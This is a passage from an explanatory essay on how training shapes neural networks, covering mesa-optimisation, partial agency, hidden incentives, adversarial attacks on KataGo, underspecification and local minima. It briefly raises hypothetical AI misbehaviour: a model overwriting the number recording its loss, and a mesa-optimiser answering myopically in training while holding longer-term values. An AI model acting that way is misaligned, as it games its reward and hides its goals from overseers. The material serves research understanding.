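In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku as qualitative and propose much simpler ways to measure implicit planning, which they apply to rhymes and question answering. Simpler tests matter because detailed explanations of a language model often hold only for the prompts that researchers examined. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast such explanations with their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights, which applies to every input.

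### Optimisation over examples in a prompt

A transformer might also optimise something quite different from moves or words. Suppose a prompt contains pairs of numbers (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a new x whose y the model has to predict. If the rule is y = wx, the model could look for the w that fits the pairs best. The loss is ½Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)². Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with learning rate ε gives w = εΣxᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for the new x is

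εΣ yᵢ(xᵢx)

The prediction after the first step is a sum of the yᵢ, each weighted in proportion to the product of its xᵢ and the new x. An attention head also adds up information from earlier positions, weighted by how they relate to the current one, and a simplified head can compute exactly this sum. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and ε = 0.1, the prediction is 3 after the first step, 4.5 after the second and 5.25 after the third, approaching the right answer of 6. Successive layers could each carry out one such step.

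Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers perform this kind of regression and so count as mesa-optimisers. If so, the search would run over the parameters of a small temporary model, and its objective would be to reduce the error on the examples in the prompt. The temporary model and its objective would disappear when the prompt ends, so the objective would be about as local as possible. Taufeeque and colleagues object that this isn't agentic behaviour, since the network doesn't choose actions to bring about an outcome. Jenner and colleagues likewise distinguish it from look-ahead, and note that many studies of learning within a prompt test behaviour without examining the mechanism.

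People disagree about how literally to take the comparison with gradient descent. In the debate over whether networks would rediscover the knapsack algorithm, one participant found the evidence inconclusive. Another pointed out that a probe could read the fitted weights from a transformer's activations, apparently more accurately in later layers, as one would expect if the transformer improved its solution gradually. The same commenter mentioned a 12-layer transformer that had learned from examples in its prompt about as well as a small network trained with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. That result is impressive, but it counts against a literal reading, because 12 layers can't carry out 5,000 steps one after another. The transformer must have used some faster method that gives similar answers.

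### Written reasoning as search

A model that reasons in writing can search for longer than a single pass allows. Sandmann and colleagues describe a reasoning model as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful chains more likely, much as AlphaZero's network learns from the moves its search selected. Bush and colleagues see a similarity between how their Sokoban agent revises its plans and the self-correction in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning.

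Here the model searches over steps and answers to the current problem, and the depth of the search depends on how much the model writes. Training usually rewards a correct final answer, but in use the model has to evaluate its own candidates, and it may use a different standard from the one rewarded in training.

Counting how often a model writes "wait" or considers a second answer has the same weakness as using a probe. The count shows that an alternative is present in the text, but not whether it affects the result. Researchers could test this by intervening on the text. They could stop the model just before it compares its candidates and ask for an answer. If the answer were the same in 95 of 100 problems, the comparison could have changed the outcome in at most 5 of them, apart from random variation between runs. They could also insert an error into one candidate and see whether the model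 then chooses another. A model that backtracks often could still show little effect in both tests if it usually returns to its first answer.

A model's account of its own computation may not be accurate. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but its activations showed separate heuristics for the rough size of the sum and its last digit. Steps that a model writes before answering may well be more informative than an explanation given afterwards, like this one, because the model reads them in later passes and they can directly affect the answer.

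### Whether any of these networks is a mesa-optimiser

The Sokoban network is the best candidate, but researchers who know it well have reached different conclusions about whether it searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it doesn't. They had found no representation of how good each plan was, and the thinking time a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The 2025 paper, which shares several authors with the earlier one, presents the same kind of network as proof that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. Its argument depends on the competition between paths and on the idea that the activations along a path work partly as a measure of its value.

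Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an objective that the system represents explicitly. The Sokoban network partly meets this requirement. Targets strengthen the paths that lead to them, obstacles weaken the paths that run into them, and the network chooses between paths by their strength. But the training reward also penalises every step, and path strength doesn't reflect length. The network usually takes the shorter route because a short path connects box and target sooner and then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers were able to use this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network therefore represents only part of its objective in path strength, and its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the procedure. Whether that makes it a mesa-optimiser depends on how strictly one reads the definition, but it does generate alternatives and select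 among them, which no one has shown for the rhymes.

These experiments indicate that some trained networks do more than react to the present input. They compute future actions and use them, on some inputs and over fairly short spans. How often they do so in ordinary use is unknown, because the chess studies deliberately selected hard puzzles. The experiments also do not show that large models have a general planner they apply to any problem.

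They also provide little evidence about whether search is local in DragonGod's sense. Leela has only played chess and the other network has only played Sokoban, so researchers can't distinguish a goal confined to the game from one that governs everything the network does. A language model could provide a better test because it works on many kinds of task. Researchers would have to find planning in several tasks, change the model's objective in one, and see whether its plans in the others change too.

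## Which inputs and outcomes training pushes on

The chess and Sokoban networks learned to plan because planning improved their results on the positions that came up in training. Training did not directly shape their behaviour in other positions. The formulas for gradient descent show how much each input counts in an update. From this we can tell where optimisation pressure acts directly and where a model's behaviour is only a by-product.

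### Averages over visited inputs

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that come with correct answers. The loss is an average over those examples:

J(θ) = Σ p(x) ℓ(x, θ)

Here ℓ(x, θ) is the loss on input x, and p(x) is the share of the training data that x makes up. These shares don't depend on the parameters, so the slope is an average with the same weights:

∂J/∂θ = Σ p(x) ∂ℓ(x, θ)/∂θ

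The inputs and their shares form the visited distribution. For any input outside it, p(x) is zero, so the term is also zero, however bad the model's answer would be.

Rare inputs have little effect on training. Suppose one in ten million of the cases from which developers draw their data is of a certain kind. The chance that a million training examples include even one of them is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. If such cases did make up one in ten million of the training examples, and a change to the parameters cut the loss on them from 10 to 0, the average loss would fall by only 10⁻⁶. If the same change raised the loss on everything else by 2 × 10⁻⁶, gradient descent would move the parameters the other way.

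In reinforcement learning, the model's own behaviour helps determine which situations it visits. For a single decision, the expected reward is Σ d(s) Σ π(a|s) R(s, a), where d(s) is how often situation s arises and R(s, a) is the reward for action a. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the gradient is again an average, this time of R(s, a) ∂log π(a|s)/∂θ. For tasks with many steps, the usual formula is

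∂J/∂θ ∝ E[A(s, a) ∂log π(a|s)/∂θ]

The average E runs over the states that the current policy visits and the actions it takes there. The advantage A(s, a) is the policy's expected total reward after taking action a in state s, minus its expected total reward from s. Training makes an action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

A habit learned by reinforcement can keep an agent away from the states in which training would correct it. For example, suppose a robot at a fork turns left 999 times in 1,000. It then has a 90% chance of never turning right in 100 episodes (separate attempts at the task). If it never turns right, training puts no direct pressure on what it would do in the right-hand corridor. In supervised learning on a fixed dataset, what the model learns doesn't affect which examples are in the dataset.

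### How a change on one input reaches others

A model still does something on inputs it has never met, and training affects what it does there because all inputs share the same parameters. Let f(x) be a network's output on x, and let g(x) be the list of slopes of that output, one for each parameter. A step of gradient descent on x changes the output on another input x′ by approximately

Δf(x′) ≈ −ε ℓ′ g(x)·g(x′)

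where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on x. The inner product g(x)·g(x′) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way.

A model with two parameters shows this. Its output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, so g(x) is x. Both parameters start at zero. The model takes one training step on the input (1, 0), whose correct answer is 1, with loss ½(f − 1)² and ε = 0.1. The output on (1, 0) rises to 0.1. On (0.8, 0.6) it rises to 0.08, on (0, 1) it stays at 0, and on (−1, 1) it falls to −0.1.

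This is generalisation, and it's why a network trained on some photographs of cats can recognise cats in others. But the step didn't use the correct answers for the other three inputs. If the right answer for (0.8, 0.6) is −1, the step has made the model worse there, and training won't reveal this unless a similar input turns up later. Fine-tuning experiments are needed to find out how far such changes reach in a large language model.

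### Consequences that earn no credit

Training also restricts which consequences of an action count. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The end of an episode is a sharper limit on which outcomes training can trace back to an action. A cleaning robot trained in day-long episodes might save time by stuffing rubbish into a cupboard. If the cupboard is full the next morning, the next episode goes badly, but training attributes the poor result to the robot's actions in that episode rather than to what it did the day before.

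Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) describes agents that optimise through some of their channels of influence and ignore others. In Demski's main example, a model learns to answer questions, and its answer to one question could make a later one easier. Suppose the first answer is a number θ between 0 and 1, which has a direct loss of θ² and leads to a loss of 2(1 − θ) on the next question. The total loss falls from 2 at θ = 0 to 1 at θ = 1. If training treats the second question as fixed, it uses only the slope of θ² and settles at θ = 0, where the total loss is twice the minimum.

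In a network, the same parameters might answer the second question, so the loss on that question does update them. Demski argues that this still wouldn't favour manipulation, because the update strengthens the parts of the network that answered the easy question well, while the parts that made it easy are only penalised on the first question. Manipulation could develop if the same parameters happened to do both, but Demski expects that to be fragile, because other parts of the network could benefit from the easy question without being penalised on the first.

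Usually this is what developers want, since a predictor should adjust its answers to fit the world rather than influence the world to make them come true. In the post, Demski tentatively argues that learning processes produce partial agency by default, because learning needs repeated attempts with feedback, which divide experience into episodes. He had previously assumed that agents tend towards full agency, in which they use every channel available to them.

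Partial agency is different from partial optimisation. An agent that searches before every action is not a partial optimiser, but it could still ignore every effect beyond the end of the episode. The claim is also about what training rewards, and a model's own goals might extend further into the future. Demski notes that a mesa-optimiser could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term values.

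One commenter suggested that a very capable model, even if short-sighted, might have the goal of controlling the number in memory that records its loss. It could then try to overwrite that number while answering the current question, with no need to influence later ones. Another commenter would be very surprised by this, because such a goal requires a detailed model of the computer, and training should find simpler goals first. Demski agreed that being short-sighted is different from fitting answers to the world, and that it may be the weaker condition.

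### When an outer process reveals a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners ignore gains of this kind. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner would not come to favour that behaviour, even with ample capacity and training.

In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, but lowers the reward on the next step by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers trained agents with γ = 0, so training credited each action only with its immediate reward. With a standard policy-gradient method, the agents learned to defect, as intended.

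Then the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, and each learner still updated itself with γ = 0. Yet in large populations the learners often came to cooperate. Those that happened to cooperate had better results when they were compared, so population-based training copied them. Similarly, in a prediction task, a learner could make its future targets easier to predict by giving a bad prediction now, and it often did so once the researchers added population-based training.

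Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also went wrong without any outer process, so a longer time horizon was only part of the explanation. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time even though γ was 0. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly cooperated right after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defected after defecting, for a reward of −½. Its estimated value for cooperation was therefore about as high as for defection, even though defecting would have earned more at every step.

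To prevent this, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner gave up reward, a different learner benefited. This mostly restored the intended behaviour in the two simple tests. Swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic and also affects which readers stay. There, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and by more. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so its results are not evidence of how large the effects are in real services.

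The experiments show that the discount factor γ and episode length aren't enough to work out which consequences training rewards, because every later selection step matters too. For example, a company that trains a recommender only on immediate clicks, but each month keeps whichever version retained the most users, is selecting for effects over a month.

### Go programs and the rings they misjudge

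KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far better than any person at ordinary Go but loses to a simple trick. Go players take turns placing stones, and capture a connected group by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo learned mostly from games against itself, as AlphaZero did, and chooses its moves with a tree search guided by its network. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move.

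Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. An early version beat the network without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the network without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

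The adversary is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, including one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start. By comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the world's strongest professional received a two-stone head start and extra time to make an official match against KataGo roughly even.

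KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested a cause. To judge whether a group is safe, the network may in effect trace it in every direction and count the empty points it finds. On a ring, it would keep circling and counting the same points, so the group would look safe. Lightvector estimates that such a rule works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, and even where it should fail, the group is often safe anyway. The network therefore "never has much pressure to learn a much more difficult algorithm". This is an informed guess, but it fits the formula for the gradient, in which an error this rare has almost no weight. Self-play also does little to make such positions more common, because both players misjudge rings in the same way and neither has a reason to aim for one.

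More search helps less than one might expect. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. Like AlphaGo, KataGo relies on its network to judge the positions where its search stops. If the network misjudges every position that contains the ring, searching more of them doesn't correct the error until the search reaches the capture. A system that combines search with learned heuristics can therefore be weak on the same inputs as its heuristics.

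### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this repair and two others by training new adversaries. The results below are all for attacks that use rings, and come from their work, Wang and colleagues, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

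| Network attacked | KataGo-style search, visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network, before any repair | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 network, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 network, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 network, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network, with more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
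| May 2024 network, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Network with a transformer design | 65,536 | 78% |

Every repaired network lost often to an opponent that plays Go badly. The win rates are only a rough measure of how well each repair worked, because the researchers used a different adversary for most networks and trained some adversaries more than others. Some of the rates also come from only 40 or 50 games.

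In the nine-round repair, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary. With enough search, the final network lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had been trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train that network, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. The repair still made attacks harder, because this adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

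The new attacks differed from the old ones in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and defend against all the variants about equally well. The network evidently generalised less widely than people do, since learning to handle one kind of ring did not reliably help it handle the next. The researchers also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot take back the stone it expects to. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

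Large rings beat both KataGo's original convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and the transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with its own blind spots. Self-play can't be the whole explanation, because in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players, and it was still vulnerable to the ring attack. According to lightvector, rings are rare in professional games too, so self-play and human games both seldom reach these positions.

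The newest network in the table dates from May 2024. KataGo's training page lists about 95 million training games in total and strong new networks from March and April 2026, but no results against ring attacks. Until someone trains new adversaries against the new networks, their strength in ordinary games is poor evidence that they can defend against such attacks.

KataGo is therefore superhuman in the positions that strong play usually produces, but worse than an amateur in some other legal positions that people easily understand. The attacks also show how hard such positions can be to find. People had noticed some years earlier that programs of this type misjudge rings, but KataGo had been in wide use for about three years before anyone built an opponent to exploit this weakness.

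### Equal scores and different behaviour

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a test score averages performance over nearly the same distribution. Two models can have the same score and behave quite differently on inputs that the test rarely or never includes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem underspecification, because the data and the training procedure don't specify which of the equally scoring models will result.

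The maze agent that seeks doors and the one that seeks red things are a simple case, because no test in mazes with red doors can tell them apart. A larger test of the same kind helps little. If one input in ten million is of the kind that matters, a test of 10,000 examples has about a 0.1% chance of including one.

More recent evidence comes from Ju and colleagues, who trained a second network on the same million games as their convolutional one, with transformer layers between the convolutional layers. Against a set of KataGo networks, the convolutional network won 53.6% of its games and the mixed one won 60.9%. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the probability that the ring attack succeeded was 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one. This is not a pure case of underspecification, because the networks' designs differ and one is somewhat stronger in general.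 Still, a developer who compared only their win rates would have seen a gap of about seven percentage points and missed the much larger difference in how they handle rings.

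## Where training stops: local minima and other resting places

Two networks trained by gradient descent can reach the same loss but learn different rules, so a model's behaviour depends partly on where training stops. Each step is proportional to the slope, so training slows almost to a halt wherever the slope is close to zero. Some of these points are the best the network can do, but at others a much better solution exists elsewhere, and training may or may not go on to find it.

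### Minima, saddle points and plateaus

At a local minimum, the slope of the loss is zero and no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. The slope is also zero at a saddle point, but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) gives the example 5x² − y², which has a saddle point at x = y = 0. Plateaus, regions where the loss is nearly flat, often surround saddle points.

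Suppose training on this example starts at x = 0 and y = 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.01. Each step then multiplies y by 1.02. The loss takes about 230 steps to fall by 0.01, then fewer than 120 more to fall by another 0.99. Someone who watched only the first 200 steps would think training had finished.

Dauphin and colleagues argue that when a large network gets stuck at a high loss, it is almost always near a saddle. A point with zero slope is a minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If each direction were independently as likely to curve up as down, one zero-slope point in 1,024 would be a minimum with ten parameters, and fewer than one in 10³⁰ with a hundred. Their fuller argument uses results from statistical physics about random functions, in which the share of directions that curve downwards at these points grows with the loss. Points with a high loss are therefore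 nearly always saddles, and the local minima are almost as low as the global one.

The argument assumes that a network's loss resembles such a random function, though the loss comes from a particular design and dataset. The researchers tested this assumption on a small network trained on shrunken images. Points with a higher loss did have more downward directions, but the curvatures didn't follow the predicted distribution exactly.

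*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves that bad local minima exist in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. For example, let the correct outputs for −1, 0 and 1 be 1, 0 and 1. Two neurons can fit these points exactly, because max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals |x|. But if both neurons receive positive inputs on all three points, the network fits a straight line to the data, and any small change to its parameters only gives another straight line. The best line is flat at 2/3, so training that reaches it will stay there. The paper shows that a network with one output and at least two hidden neurons has infinitely many such minima on any dataset of distinct points that a linear model can't fit.

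This proves that the minima exist, but not that training reaches them. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) tested that by training small networks to imitate a target network with the same number of neurons. Out of 1,000 runs for each size, 0.3% got stuck in a bad minimum with 6 neurons, 34.6% with 10 and 94% with 20. When the trained network had one more neuron than the 20-neuron target, the share fell to 49.1%, and with two or more extra neurons, no runs at any size were found to end in a bad minimum. The target networks had at most 20 neurons, but the result fits the common experience that networks with plenty of spare parameters reach a low training loss.

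### Paths between solutions

Researchers have found that they can usually connect two separately trained solutions of a large network by a path along which the loss stays low, a property called mode connectivity. This makes it misleading to picture the solutions as lying in separate valleys. The low-loss path may have to curve. For example, the loss (x² + y² − 1)² is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1, so it stays at zero along the circle from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), but the straight line between those points passes through the centre, where the loss is 1.

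To test the straight path between parameters θ_A and θ_B, researchers measure the loss at αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B for values of α between 0 and 1. If the loss rises in between, there is a barrier. Some barriers arise only because the two networks order their neurons differently. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so careful researchers try to match up the neurons first.

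*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses barriers to compare 100 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the last layer. They fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between the groups. On ordinary test sentences, the larger group averaged 84.4% accuracy and the smaller group, of 12 models, averaged 83.9%.

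The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". The larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller 9.6%. The smaller group behaved as if a sentence were an unordered set of words, while the larger group relied on shortcuts that take some account of grammar. Both groups scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, though a model that always answered "yes, it follows" would score 0%.

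In a related task about duplicate questions, models near the middle of either group moved further into it as training went on. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the groups occupy distinct local minima that can trap training. However, they also found curved paths of nearly constant loss between models from different groups, so the groups are not completely separated by a barrier of high loss. Because the loss hardly changes along these paths, training does little to move a model along them, which can keep it in place almost as well as a barrier would. RoBERTa, which has the same design but longer pretraining, showed no clear groups and handled the misleading sentences better.

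Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. In some training images, they added a small box whose position gave away the correct label. They found curved low-loss paths between networks that used the box and networks that used the picture itself, but no straight ones, even after matching up the networks' neurons. They conjecture that two solutions with no straight low-loss path between them must rely on different features of the input, but they prove this only for a simplified case.

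They also fine-tuned networks on 2,500 images without boxes to try to remove the networks' reliance on the box. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly failed. Their method moves the network to the far side of a barrier and trains it to represent images similarly with and without boxes. The results below are for networks that had seen boxes in 60% of their original training images.

| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after crossing a barrier |
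|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the label | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box matches the label, but the picture shows something else | 83.4% | 8.75% |

A developer who tested only on images without boxes would have slightly preferred the network that still followed the box. The new method worked less well on a dataset with 100 kinds of object. Ordinary fine-tuning with a large learning rate could also change the rule, but Lubana and colleagues warn that it is likely to destroy much of what the network had learned.

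### A trap in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can stop at a poor policy even when only two numbers need adjusting. Suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or go right with probability p and face another choice. There, it goes right with probability q for a reward of 10, and otherwise goes left for −5. Its expected reward is

J = (1 − p) + p[10q − 5(1 − q)] = 1 + p(15q − 6)

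The best policy always goes right and earns 10. The slope of J is 15q − 6 with respect to p and 15p with respect to q. While q is below 0.4, going right loses reward on average, so training lowers p. It also raises q, but more slowly as p falls.

Adding the two changes shows how this ends. With learning rate ε, one step changes p + q by

ε(15q − 6) + ε(15p) = 15ε(p + q − 0.4)

If p + q starts below 0.4, the sum falls by more at each step. Since q never falls, p must drop to 0, where the reward is 1. If the sum starts above 0.4, it keeps rising. Then p can't reach 0 while q is still below 0.4, because their sum would be below 0.4. So q passes 0.4 first, after which p rises too, and both end at 1.

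With ε = 0.01, an agent that starts at p = 0.2 and q = 0.1 stops going right on the sixth step, when q is about 0.19. If q starts at 0.3 instead, it passes 0.4 on the fourth step, when p has fallen to about 0.17, and the agent goes on to earn 10. If p and q start at random values between 0 and 1, 8% of agents end in the trap.

Like the robot that kept turning left at the fork, a trapped agent gets no training on the choice it avoids. Going right slightly more often would lower its reward, and changing q alone would not change it. Going right would become worthwhile only if the agent got better at the later choice, which it can't practise without going right.

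In practice, policies usually compute a probability with a function such as p = 1/(1 + e^−a), and training adjusts a. p can approach 0 but never reach it, so the trap becomes a plateau. If the agent computes both probabilities this way and training follows the exact slope in tiny steps, the agent that starts at p = 0.2 and q = 0.1 recovers after p falls to about 0.03. But if q starts at 0.02, p falls to about five in a billion before it recovers. An agent that learns from its own attempts instead of the exact slope would almost certainly never go right again in any realistic amount of training.

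### When an easy feature stops the learning of others

A network may also stop learning because an easy rule has already made its loss small. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network that learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Learning to play chess and learning to follow the arrows both give zero training loss, but following the arrows is much easier. Once the network does so, training no longer pushes it towards learning chess. A learned heuristic can therefore prevent search from developing even in a network with ample capacity for it.

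Examples that a network already classifies correctly and confidently hardly change it further. When the correct label is +1 or −1, a common loss is log(1 + e^−m), where the margin m is the network's output multiplied by the label. The size of each update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0 but 0.0067 at m = 5.

Suppose every example has an easy feature of size 3 and a hard feature of size 1, both with the same sign as the label. The output is a weighted sum of the two, with weights that start at zero. Gradient descent keeps the weights in the ratio 3 to 1, so when the margin reaches 5 they are 1.5 and 0.5. The easy feature contributes 4.5 to the margin and the hard one 0.5. If the hard feature were the only one, its weight would have to reach 5 to give the same margin. If the easy feature later has the opposite sign to the label, the margin becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the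 network is confidently wrong even though the hard feature still has the correct sign.

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. The 2020 paper proves a more general version, in which strengthening one feature weakens the network's response to another. The proof assumes two classes, two interacting features and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters.

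In experiments, larger networks also tend to learn simple rules, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used artificial data in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The networks did no better than chance when the researchers scrambled the simple feature, but still separated the classes perfectly when all the complex ones were scrambled.

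*Gradient Starvation* describes networks trained to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but about 40% on the group the network classified worst. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights, which in theory lets the network learn each feature independently, raised accuracy on the worst group to 83% but lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%.

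Their test with coloured digits is harder to interpret. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images but 23.7% on test images where the link between colour and label was reversed. The penalty raised test accuracy to 68.4%. But a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted 80–90% in training. Any method that minimised the training loss would have used the colour. The researchers also used the reversed test images to choose their settings, which developers usually can't do.

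More data can remove some shortcuts. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest message that describes both a rule and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong on 5% of examples, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the simple rule takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the complex rule gives the shorter message after about 3,100 examples. But if the simple rule is also right on every training example, as with the red arrows, no amount of similar data will favour the complex one. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between features in the order this account predicts. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers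 often rely on such data because they have no general definition of a "feature".

### Leaving an apparent end point

A network sometimes keeps changing long after its training seems to have finished. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) reports on a network that learned modular addition (as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2). The network had memorised its training examples by step 200, but it took until step 7,600 to generalise to new ones. Its first hidden layer kept changing between those steps, and the final network was simpler, by the paper's measure, than the one that had memorised the examples.

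The memorising network had therefore not reached a true resting place. Its parameters were still being pushed, perhaps by a slight remaining slope in the loss or a penalty on large weights. But longer training doesn't always help, since the BERT models in the middle of their groups became more settled as training continued. A flat loss curve doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

Some researchers think that pauses of this kind are a normal part of learning. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes training that starts from very small weights and moves from one saddle to the next. The loss stays nearly flat around each saddle and drops sharply in between, and the network's function becomes more complex at every stage. Mathematicians have proved this pattern for linear networks and for some two-layer networks on particular data, but not for the full training of deep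 networks.

*Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks of many sizes and designs learn simple statistics first. They learn the differences between class averages, then how features vary together, and only later more intricate patterns. The paper also raises the possibility that networks are really biased towards patterns that are very common in the data, and that common patterns in nature happen to be simple.

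Singular learning theory is an attempt to explain the stages mathematically. It measures the complexity of a solution by how many nearby parameter settings do almost as well. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) defines this measure, the local learning coefficient λ, as the number for which the volume of settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Here ε is a small margin, not the learning rate, and a low λ means a simple solution. According to the theory, the favoured solution is the one with the smallest nL + λ log n, where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss. As n grows, the loss matters more, and the favoured solution can jump from a simple one to a more complex and accurate one.

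The two-choice game shows both the idea and its main weakness. In the trap, q can take any value below 0.4 without changing the reward, so the nearly equivalent settings form a strip whose area is proportional to ε, and λ is 1. At the best policy, both probabilities must be close to 1, so the nearly equivalent settings form a triangle whose area is proportional to ε², and λ is 2. The trap is simpler but earns 9 less reward per episode, so the theory favours the best policy almost immediately, but gradient ascent from a bad start never reaches it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains that researchers model training as an idealised Bayesian learner and then test the predictions on real networks. That learner compares all parameter settings at once, whereas gradient descent has to move from one to another.

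In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They predicted that agents would move from simple policies with high regret (reward lost compared with the best policy) to complex ones with low regret. In a small grid world, regret did fall in sharp steps while λ rose. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, most of the evidence for λ comes from matching its changes, after training, to events already known, and nobody has yet predicted such a transition before it happened.

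A language model also differs greatly from a grid world because it has far too many possible responses for training to try them all. Language models never give a word a probability of exactly zero, so in principle a good but neglected strategy remains available. Whether training finds it depends on how often the model tries it. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 10,000, and training compares 16 attempts. The chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.16%. When all 16 fail, they earn the same reward, so none has an advantage over the others and the update for that problem is zero. The model may then keep its old habit throughout training, even though it was capable of a better strategy from the start.

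## Specialised parts for particular tasks

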